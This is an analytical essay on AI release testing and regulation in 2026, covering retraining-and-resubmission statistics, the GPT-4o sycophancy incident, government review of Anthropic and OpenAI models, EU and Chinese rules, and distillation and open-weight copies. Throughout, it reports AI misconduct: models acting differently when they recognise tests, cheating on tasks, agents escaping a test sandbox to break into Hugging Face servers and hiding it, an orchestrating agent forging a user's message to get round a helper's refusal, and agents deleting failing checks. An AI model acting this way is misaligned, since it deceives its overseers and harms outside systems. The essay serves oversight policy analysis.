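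The reliability of a pass depends on what the developer does between attempts. Suppose a company retrains its failed agent before each new submission, and each retraining has a 10% chance of curing the fault. Cured agents always pass, and uncured ones pass 20% of the time. On average, 100 submissions would include ten cured agents, which all pass, and 90 uncured ones, of which 18 pass. Nearly two-thirds of the agents that pass are therefore still harmful, even though the test catches 80% of harmful submissions.

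The share of passing agents that are harmful rises to 82% if the company trains on the test's own scenarios and uncured agents then pass half the time. The share would be only 17% if half of all retrainings cured the fault and uncured agents again passed 20% of the time. Repeated submission selects for agents that pass the test, and it selects for safe agents only to the extent that curing the fault is the easiest way to pass.

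Developers can reduce the problem by keeping tests separate from training. Anthropic reports that its alignment tests share no tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with its training, except where marked. A regulator could also ask to see the failed attempts, since a company that needed ten tries probably has a low cure rate.

### Models that recognise tests

These calculations are unreliable if an agent behaves differently during a test. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and some then change their behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

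The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's own investigations on how often models internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Models don't always say when they think they are being tested, as Anthropic reported of Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

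Cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious from transcripts of an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some, the model apparently thought it was in a test and behaved well. In others, it apparently thought the situation was fake and took an unauthorized action, which would make an audit too pessimistic.

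*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that measured how often models cheated on a task with and without a statement that it was a test. With the statement, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. If the result holds up, a gate with a 10% limit could pass an agent that cheats a third of the time outside tests. Running more trials would only give a more precise estimate of how often it cheats during tests.

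### A doubtful update that OpenAI released anyway

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had gone through the company's normal review, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that review failed to stop it.

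The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop releases, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy. So the update passed the existing tests. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against good scores and a trial in which a small group of users liked the new version, then launched the update.

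That trial measured something close to fitness. Users often like agreeable answers, so their approval was weak evidence of whether the agreeableness was harmful. OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. The same bias therefore affected both the training and the trial, and a larger trial would have had it too. OpenAI later committed to treating behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative.

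### Incidents before any release decision

The most serious agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened earlier in a model's life. In July, its agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one.

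OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some signals in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also disclosed that agents had broken into its own systems during internal tests and had sometimes tried to hide it, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

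These agents were all in internal testing, so even a flawless release gate would not have prevented the damage. METR had recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Such tests also have to be secure, because in these incidents the testing itself caused the harm. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing.

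OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Before the release began, the company's own tests found that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's had, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI published the finding and went ahead with the release.

### Catching failures after release

Defenders of testing can reply that no single test has to be perfect if developers keep testing after deployment and trace the failures. A harmful variant that has a 20% chance of passing each test has only about a 0.03% chance of passing five independent ones. Deployment also provides much larger samples than laboratories have. A fault that appears once in a million uses will appear about 1,000 times in a billion.

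The GPT-4o case supports this reply. OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday, and by Sunday user feedback and other signals had made clear a problem that its pre-deployment review had missed. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

But OpenAI could do this because it ran the model on its own servers and could replace it for everyone. A company can also usually tolerate discovering sycophancy late. A dangerous-capability evaluation needs a high detection rate the first time, because otherwise a successful attack could be the first evidence that a model helps people build biological weapons. Monitoring is a better backup for faults that are frequent, visible and reversible.

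Tracing can also miss incidents or find them late. After Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the testing partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5, which was already on the market, had done the same on the same test. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems, found three and missed a fourth. OpenAI told ITPro that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment in training, testing or deployment. Without one, a company may not learn that a competitor has already traced the fault it is looking for.

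### Agents tested one at a time

Most gates test one agent from one developer, but agents increasingly work together. For example, the bug-repair agent might log every check it deletes, while another company's review agent approves any change that passes the remaining checks. Each could do well in its own test, but a customer who connects them could ship broken code because the review agent never reads the log.

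Something similar happened during Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1. A helper agent refused to handle a code review without a direct order from the user. The agent in charge started a new helper and gave it a message written as if the user had sent it. A safeguard blocked the command. A test of the first helper alone would have shown a correct refusal.

A single product can contain several models. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, an older model may answer it instead. Anthropic tested this combination with malicious instructions hidden in coding tasks, and without further safeguards the attacks succeeded in 57% of attempts. All the successful attacks came through the older model and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these were only the requests that the filters let through. Additional safeguards cut the overall success rate to 13%.

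Agents can also combine their abilities. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI concluded from the breach that its models were "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. When agents share a memory, one compromised agent can corrupt the others. Lin and colleagues count this among the risks that defences designed for a fixed agent don't address.

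Testing the combinations is hard because there are so many. Fifty variants form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A developer also may not have access to its competitors' agents. Anthropic's audit approximates these combinations by having the investigator model play the other agents, which the company admits may not reproduce how real ones interact. Running many real agents together in a simulated workplace would be more informative, but the result would apply only to that mix of agents, and the mix changes with every major release. Such a test would also need a rule for which developer fails when two agents are harmful only together.

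## Which developers and models do the gates of 2026 cover?

A test covers only the model variants submitted to it, and in December 2026 few developers have to submit any. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Britain tests models when their developers agree. China requires an assessment before a chatbot opens to the public, but the assessment mostly concerns what the chatbot says. Most tests that can stop a release are still ones that companies run on their own models.

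The US government has more influence than these formal rules indicate. In June 2026 it forced one company's newest models off the market and persuaded another to delay a launch, within weeks of issuing a policy that disclaims any licensing of AI models.

### The June order

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some of them on unreleased models. On May 5, it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI soon had to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its own policy.

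That policy was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

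The order provides a test and a threshold above which a model becomes eligible for review, but it specifies no consequence if the review goes badly. The threshold concerns only cyberattacks, so a model would not cross it by being able to help someone make a biological weapon or by faking its results when working as an agent. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

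The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless treats the order as a real change, because it sets up classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the order, the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outsider in a position to catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the models before the agencies decide.

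### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

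The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that an activity needs an export license. The department had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but an order covering all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented.

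The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. If Anthropic is right, the order barely limited access to dangerous capabilities, because users could switch to another model.

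Access came back in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised to expand the government's early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

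This was a recall, since both models were already on sale. Both had also been tested. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had probed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a comparably narrow weakness, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

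### OpenAI's delayed launch

In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

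OpenAI complied on June 26. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that around 20 organizations had access. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI said that it had told the government about the partners' participation, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

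CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the limited preview began.

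### A framework nobody outside can read

On August 4, officials took Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies through the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. They did not plan to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

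Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. During a 30-day review before release, a model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public release as possible. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework.

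In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing legislation. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

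The administration's secrecy weakens the gate's deterrent effect. A company might drop a risky design if it expected the design to fail, but developers cannot design to a threshold they don't know. Hiding the test questions is useful because it stops developers from training a model to pass them. That reason doesn't justify hiding the definition of who must take the test, which the administration has also done.

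### Six signatures

The next step was an accord that Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
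- An external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three.

The accord covers a broader set of risks than the June order, with biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks. It also asks companies to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems unintentionally. It creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

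According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies accepted two deadlines. By December 31, each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also check each company against controls that the company designed, so an audit could find that the controls work perfectly even if the company's threshold is far too lax.

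### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the arrangement voluntary in name only. In its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who also wrote the list of open questions, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to a restriction it openly disliked two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline. Conner worries most about favoritism. A president who secretly controls early access and release dates could give the newest models to one political party's committee and not the other's, or hold back a company while its competitor launches. He notes that the administration was already fighting in federal court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

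The official reply is based on the order's text and on the fact that each company made its own decision. Some evidence supports it. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation. The government also has not publicly refused any model permanently.

Section 3(c) of the order only prevents anyone from reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing, so the White House official overstated its effect in telling Axios that the order bars such licensing. The Commerce Department kept its powers under export law and used them ten days later to impose a license requirement. The framework is voluntary, but the government also has a compulsory power that it has shown it will use. A developer that considers skipping the review has to guess whether Commerce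 would respond.

That uncertainty probably leads developers to submit their models for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone through government testing, and Google said in July that it had given the government a new cybersecurity model before release. But the pressure reaches only companies that the US government can easily hurt, and the coverage could disappear if the White House changed its attitude. The arrangement also lacks the usual features of a licensing law, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Carvao warns that without such limits a safety review can drift into a licensing regime, and asks Congress to define the narrow class of systems that need review.

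### State laws that ask for disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws, but none makes a release depend on a test result. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on large developers. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act imposes similar duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

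Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

These laws let each developer choose its own thresholds, and a company with weak tests could comply fully if it described them honestly. The laws affect gates indirectly, by making it more embarrassing and legally riskier for a company to ignore a threshold it has published. They may also make the detection rate easier to estimate, since incident reports reveal some of what the tests missed.

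### Europe, Britain and China

The EU AI Act comes closer to a legal gate. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Under Articles 51 and 55, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. Under Articles 92 and 93, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but the provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

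*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposing views of how far the EU's rules reach beyond Europe. On one view, a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe, so the rules change little elsewhere. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed compliance guide that companies can sign, apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so signatories would end up following the Code worldwide. Both views could be right about different duties. A company can prepare a risk assessment for Europe alone, but if it trains a dangerous tendency out of a model, users of that model in every country get the safer version.

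Skeptics also doubt that the Commission will use its powers. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who points to repeated delays in implementing the Act and thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

Britain relies on developers to cooperate. Its AI Security Institute is technically strong, and developers such as Anthropic give it access to models before launch, but it cannot stop a release. Its work can still uncover problems that are unwelcome to companies. In July 2026 it published an account of nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, when agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

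China has the most gate-like procedure, but it targets a different kind of harm. Article 17 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under Article 4, services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or discriminates, among other things.

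*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, turned this into a test. It listed 31 risks, most of them about illegal, discriminatory or infringing content. Assessors had to ask the model at least 1,000 sampled questions, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. This is a propensity evaluation, so it would not show whether the model can break into a network. Article 2 of the Measures also exempts organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

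Carvao compares Washington to Beijing because both governments want to see powerful models early, in case enforcement after release comes too late. The comparison is fair on timing, but the two governments are looking for such different things that a pass in one country is weak evidence of the result in the other.

### Twenty other jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that are influential in AI policy but host no frontier developer. As of July 30, 2026, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, model evaluation, bans on some uses or abilities, and reporting of serious incidents. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

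The prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how people use a system as what the system can do, so enforcement tends to come after harm has occurred. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample had the power to act on their findings.

Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding obligations on AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. All four must govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax.

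### The map in December 2026

| Scheme | Who is covered | What triggers it | Who tests | Can it block a release? | Open-weight models | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Developers of closed frontier models who take part | State-of-the-art abilities with national security risks | Federal agencies | Not by itself; export controls are a separate power | Excluded | Limits on access during the 30-day review |
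| White House accord | Six signatories | Training or deploying a frontier model | The company and an auditor it hires | No | No exclusion reported | Included, under the company's own controls |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Mainly the size of the model and the developer | The developer; in Illinois also an independent auditor from 2028 | No | Not exempt in California or New York | Risk summaries in California and New York |
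| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | More than $10^{25}$ training operations, or designation by the Commission | The provider; the Commission can run its own tests | No prior approval, but the Commission can order a restriction or recall | Included if they carry systemic risk | Partly included |
| Britain | Developers who agree | Agreement with the developer | AI Security Institute | No | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
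| China | Public services that can shape opinion | Offering the service in mainland China | The provider, with a filing to the regulator | Yes, for public services | Included when part of a public service | Exempt |

The share of release attempts that must pass a gate, $c$, depends on the behavior being tested, the developer and the jurisdiction. In the United States, informal coverage of cyberattack ability is probably close to complete for the newest closed models from the three leading American companies. Coverage is close to zero for an agent that deletes failing checks. The European duty to evaluate systemic risks might cover some kinds of deception, but no one has set a threshold for whether a model reports bugs honestly.

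The rules also apply mostly to models and the large companies that train them, but harm often depends on how a model is later adapted. A small firm could adapt another company's approved model and sell it as a bug-repair agent. The firm would fall below the revenue and computing thresholds in the American state laws, and the federal review would not cover its product.

### What Congress could add

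Several bills would write federal testing into law. Among those with published analyses, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would go furthest towards compulsory coverage. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation program and would bar those who refuse from deploying their systems, but it would not require a particular score. The evaluations would cover scheming and loss of control as well as dangerous abilities, so the bill would add propensity testing, which the June order lacks. Regulators could request code, data and trained parameters.

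Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that enforcement under the bill would apply only when a company releases a system externally. A company could use the same system internally without penalty, however dangerous it was.

The Center for American Progress describes the more recent FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the problems of the current arrangement. The Center wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Its proposal would cover open-weight models. Anthropic has also asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

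A statute of this kind would make the existing pressure fairer and more durable, but it might not widen coverage. If Congress wrote the August framework into law unchanged, the same few companies would face the same review. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

### Open-weight models

The federal framework excludes open-weight models, which developers control least after release. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone within hours, but nobody can do that to a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a reason to test open-weight models more carefully before release.

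One argument for the exclusion is that publication lets independent researchers examine a model. Another is that if a review slowed American open models, it might mainly help Chinese ones, which are already the strongest available. Restricting a model after release would also be futile in most cases, and the framework accepts this. But none of these is a reason for the developer of an unusually capable open model to skip the test before release, when holding the model back would still work.

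The exclusion also allows regulatory arbitrage, because a company that expects trouble in the 30-day review could avoid it by publishing its model's parameters. Most leading developers make their money selling access to closed models, so few are likely to do this just to save a month. A company that is behind its competitors and wants attention more than subscriptions would be more tempted.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Article 53(2) removes that exemption for models with systemic risk. The Commission's ability to enforce these requirements depends on where the developer is located.

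### Developers with no business in the jurisdiction

Governments enforce these rules mainly by threatening something the developer values, such as access to customers, a license, a contract or the freedom of its staff. A developer without an office, revenue or employees in a country has little to lose there. The June export order stopped Anthropic because Anthropic is an American company, but it could not have stopped Moonshot, even though Anthropic found that Moonshot's model could do what had worried the government.

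The EU Act applies to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. But a foreign company that only posts a model for download can ignore a fine, so the Commission would have more success acting against the websites that host the model and the European firms that build on it. New York's law has a narrower territorial scope, as Kwon and Casper note.

Under Article 20 of China's Interim Measures, the regulator can have Chinese network operators take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice can mean blocking it. In the two-market model above, this reduces the inflow $m$ directly, without the developer's cooperation. It works much better against a website than against a file that people have already copied. The same machinery also blocks political speech, and most democracies would not want to adopt it.

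Small developers inside the jurisdiction are a milder form of the same gap. The thresholds of 2026 use computing power and revenue as proxies for danger, which spares start-ups a burden they could hardly bear. These proxies become less reliable as it takes less computing power to reach a given level of ability. If a model needs $10^{26}$ operations to train one year, an equally capable model may need far fewer a few years later and would then fall outside coverage.

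### Use inside the company

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a working system available only within the organization that developed it. Such use can carry added risks even though the users are employees. Companies often give their staff "helpful-only" versions without the usual refusals, and they may let an internal agent read private code, change other software or start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

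The laws differ in how they cover internal use. Kwon and Casper think the EU Act probably covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. The California and New York laws mention internal use explicitly but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Both require quarterly summaries of the risks. Neither specifies which changes to a system require a new disclosure between those summaries, and a company might retrain its internal agents many times in three months. The average quality of a test matters less if the system has changed since the test, as with the gate that acts only every second round.

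Regulators would also have trouble finding out when an internal system misbehaves, because it wouldn't draw the user complaints, press investigations and attention from competitors that a public product does. Regulators need information to know which company to investigate, but often they can get it only by investigating. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before the trials begin.

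The American review is poorly timed to address internal use. It takes place in the 30 days before a model goes to outside partners, and officials have asked for versions close to release. By then, a company may have used the model internally for months. CAISI's review of GPT-5.6 concerned its launch to customers, and no American law required a government test before OpenAI ran the internal exercise in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The September accord does cover training, but the company again does its own checks at that stage.

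Internal agents are a tiny part of the deployed population, which could justify the focus on public release, but they have a disproportionate influence on future models because companies use them to write code and run experiments for those models. An internal agent that fakes its test results could make its successors look safer than they are. Outsiders would probably first hear of this from an employee who chose to report it. California protects covered employees who report such things, but according to Kwon and Casper's analysis, New York's law does not.

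## How, and how soon, do withheld abilities reach users by other routes?

The best available clue to displacement ($r$) is how long an ability stays with one company before users can get it elsewhere. Most of the data concern hacking, and the best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to selected partners because it was so good at attacking software.

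### A competitor reaches the same level

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

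OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, apparently developed through its own research. The model passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder noted that the difference on the expert tasks was within the margin of error. Judging by these tests, Anthropic's restriction kept the ability scarce for a few weeks.

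Later testing showed a larger gap between the two models. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for the early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

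*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four closed models on public release had completed The Last Ones by late July. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to see the most they could do, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. So when a second closed developer catches up, the ability reaches users only as far as that developer's filters and account checks allow.

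### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can also catch up by *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. A company that distills a competitor's model can gain some of its abilities without repeating the research behind them.

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios described a covert internal platform for large-scale distillation and alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. He avoided condemning distillation itself, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration was defending "legitimate" distillation and open-weight models that same week.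 Earlier in the year, Anthropic had accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of distilling Claude. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied five days later in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the accusation lacks any actual evidence and ignores how soon Chinese models come out after American ones. It added that the complaint is a double standard because many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

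The timing gives some reason to doubt that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude models. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3 on July 16, which is not long to collect a competitor's outputs and train a very large model on them. But a developer can add such data late in training, and earlier Claude models had been available for much longer, so the dates don't settle the question.

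The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for the accusation in Kimi K3's uneven scores. The model comes close to the best American ones on general benchmarks but falls far behind them on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but very little about exploits. A model trained on those answers might show the same imbalance.

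That would explain the scores, but the weakness could also be common among open models, since GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a different Chinese developer, did even worse on the same exploit tests. If The Decoder is right, though, the filters that Anthropic uses to stop customers from misusing Fable also slow the spread of the ability to other developers' models. Withholding a model completely should work better, because outsiders then have no outputs to train on.

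Filters for dangerous topics would not stop a bad habit from passing to another agent. If a rival trained its own agent on the bug-repair agent's completed jobs, the new agent could well learn to delete failing checks too, unless the rival noticed the faked repairs and removed them.

### Copies of open models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or filter how people use their own copies, or ban them from using the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out in July 2026. A published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. The safeguards on the open models that AISI tested were little obstacle.

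Laufer and colleagues' study of Hugging Face provides the most complete public counts of what happens to open models after release. The ten largest model families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Most of the copying therefore happens in a burst, so a regulator who wanted to influence a model family would have to act early.

Developers sometimes try to control later copies through the license. Google's Gemma license, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the terms too. Laufer and colleagues compared the licenses of 320,065 pairs of parent and offspring models and found that the offspring had a different license in about 15% of pairs. The most common changes from the Gemma license were to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licenses, which contain no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that pressure towards openness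 outweighs the fear of legal action.

If the 15% chance of a license change were the same in every generation, the original license would survive five generations only about 44% of the time ($0.85^5 \approx 0.44$). That is an average over all licenses, and restrictive ones may well disappear faster. If a gate allowed a model's release on condition that nobody used it for certain purposes, the license would be an unreliable way to keep that condition in force over many generations.

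Modified models are also hard to track. About 30% of derivative models in the data have descriptions containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A regulator looking for models closely related to a blocked design would learn little from descriptions that software filled in.

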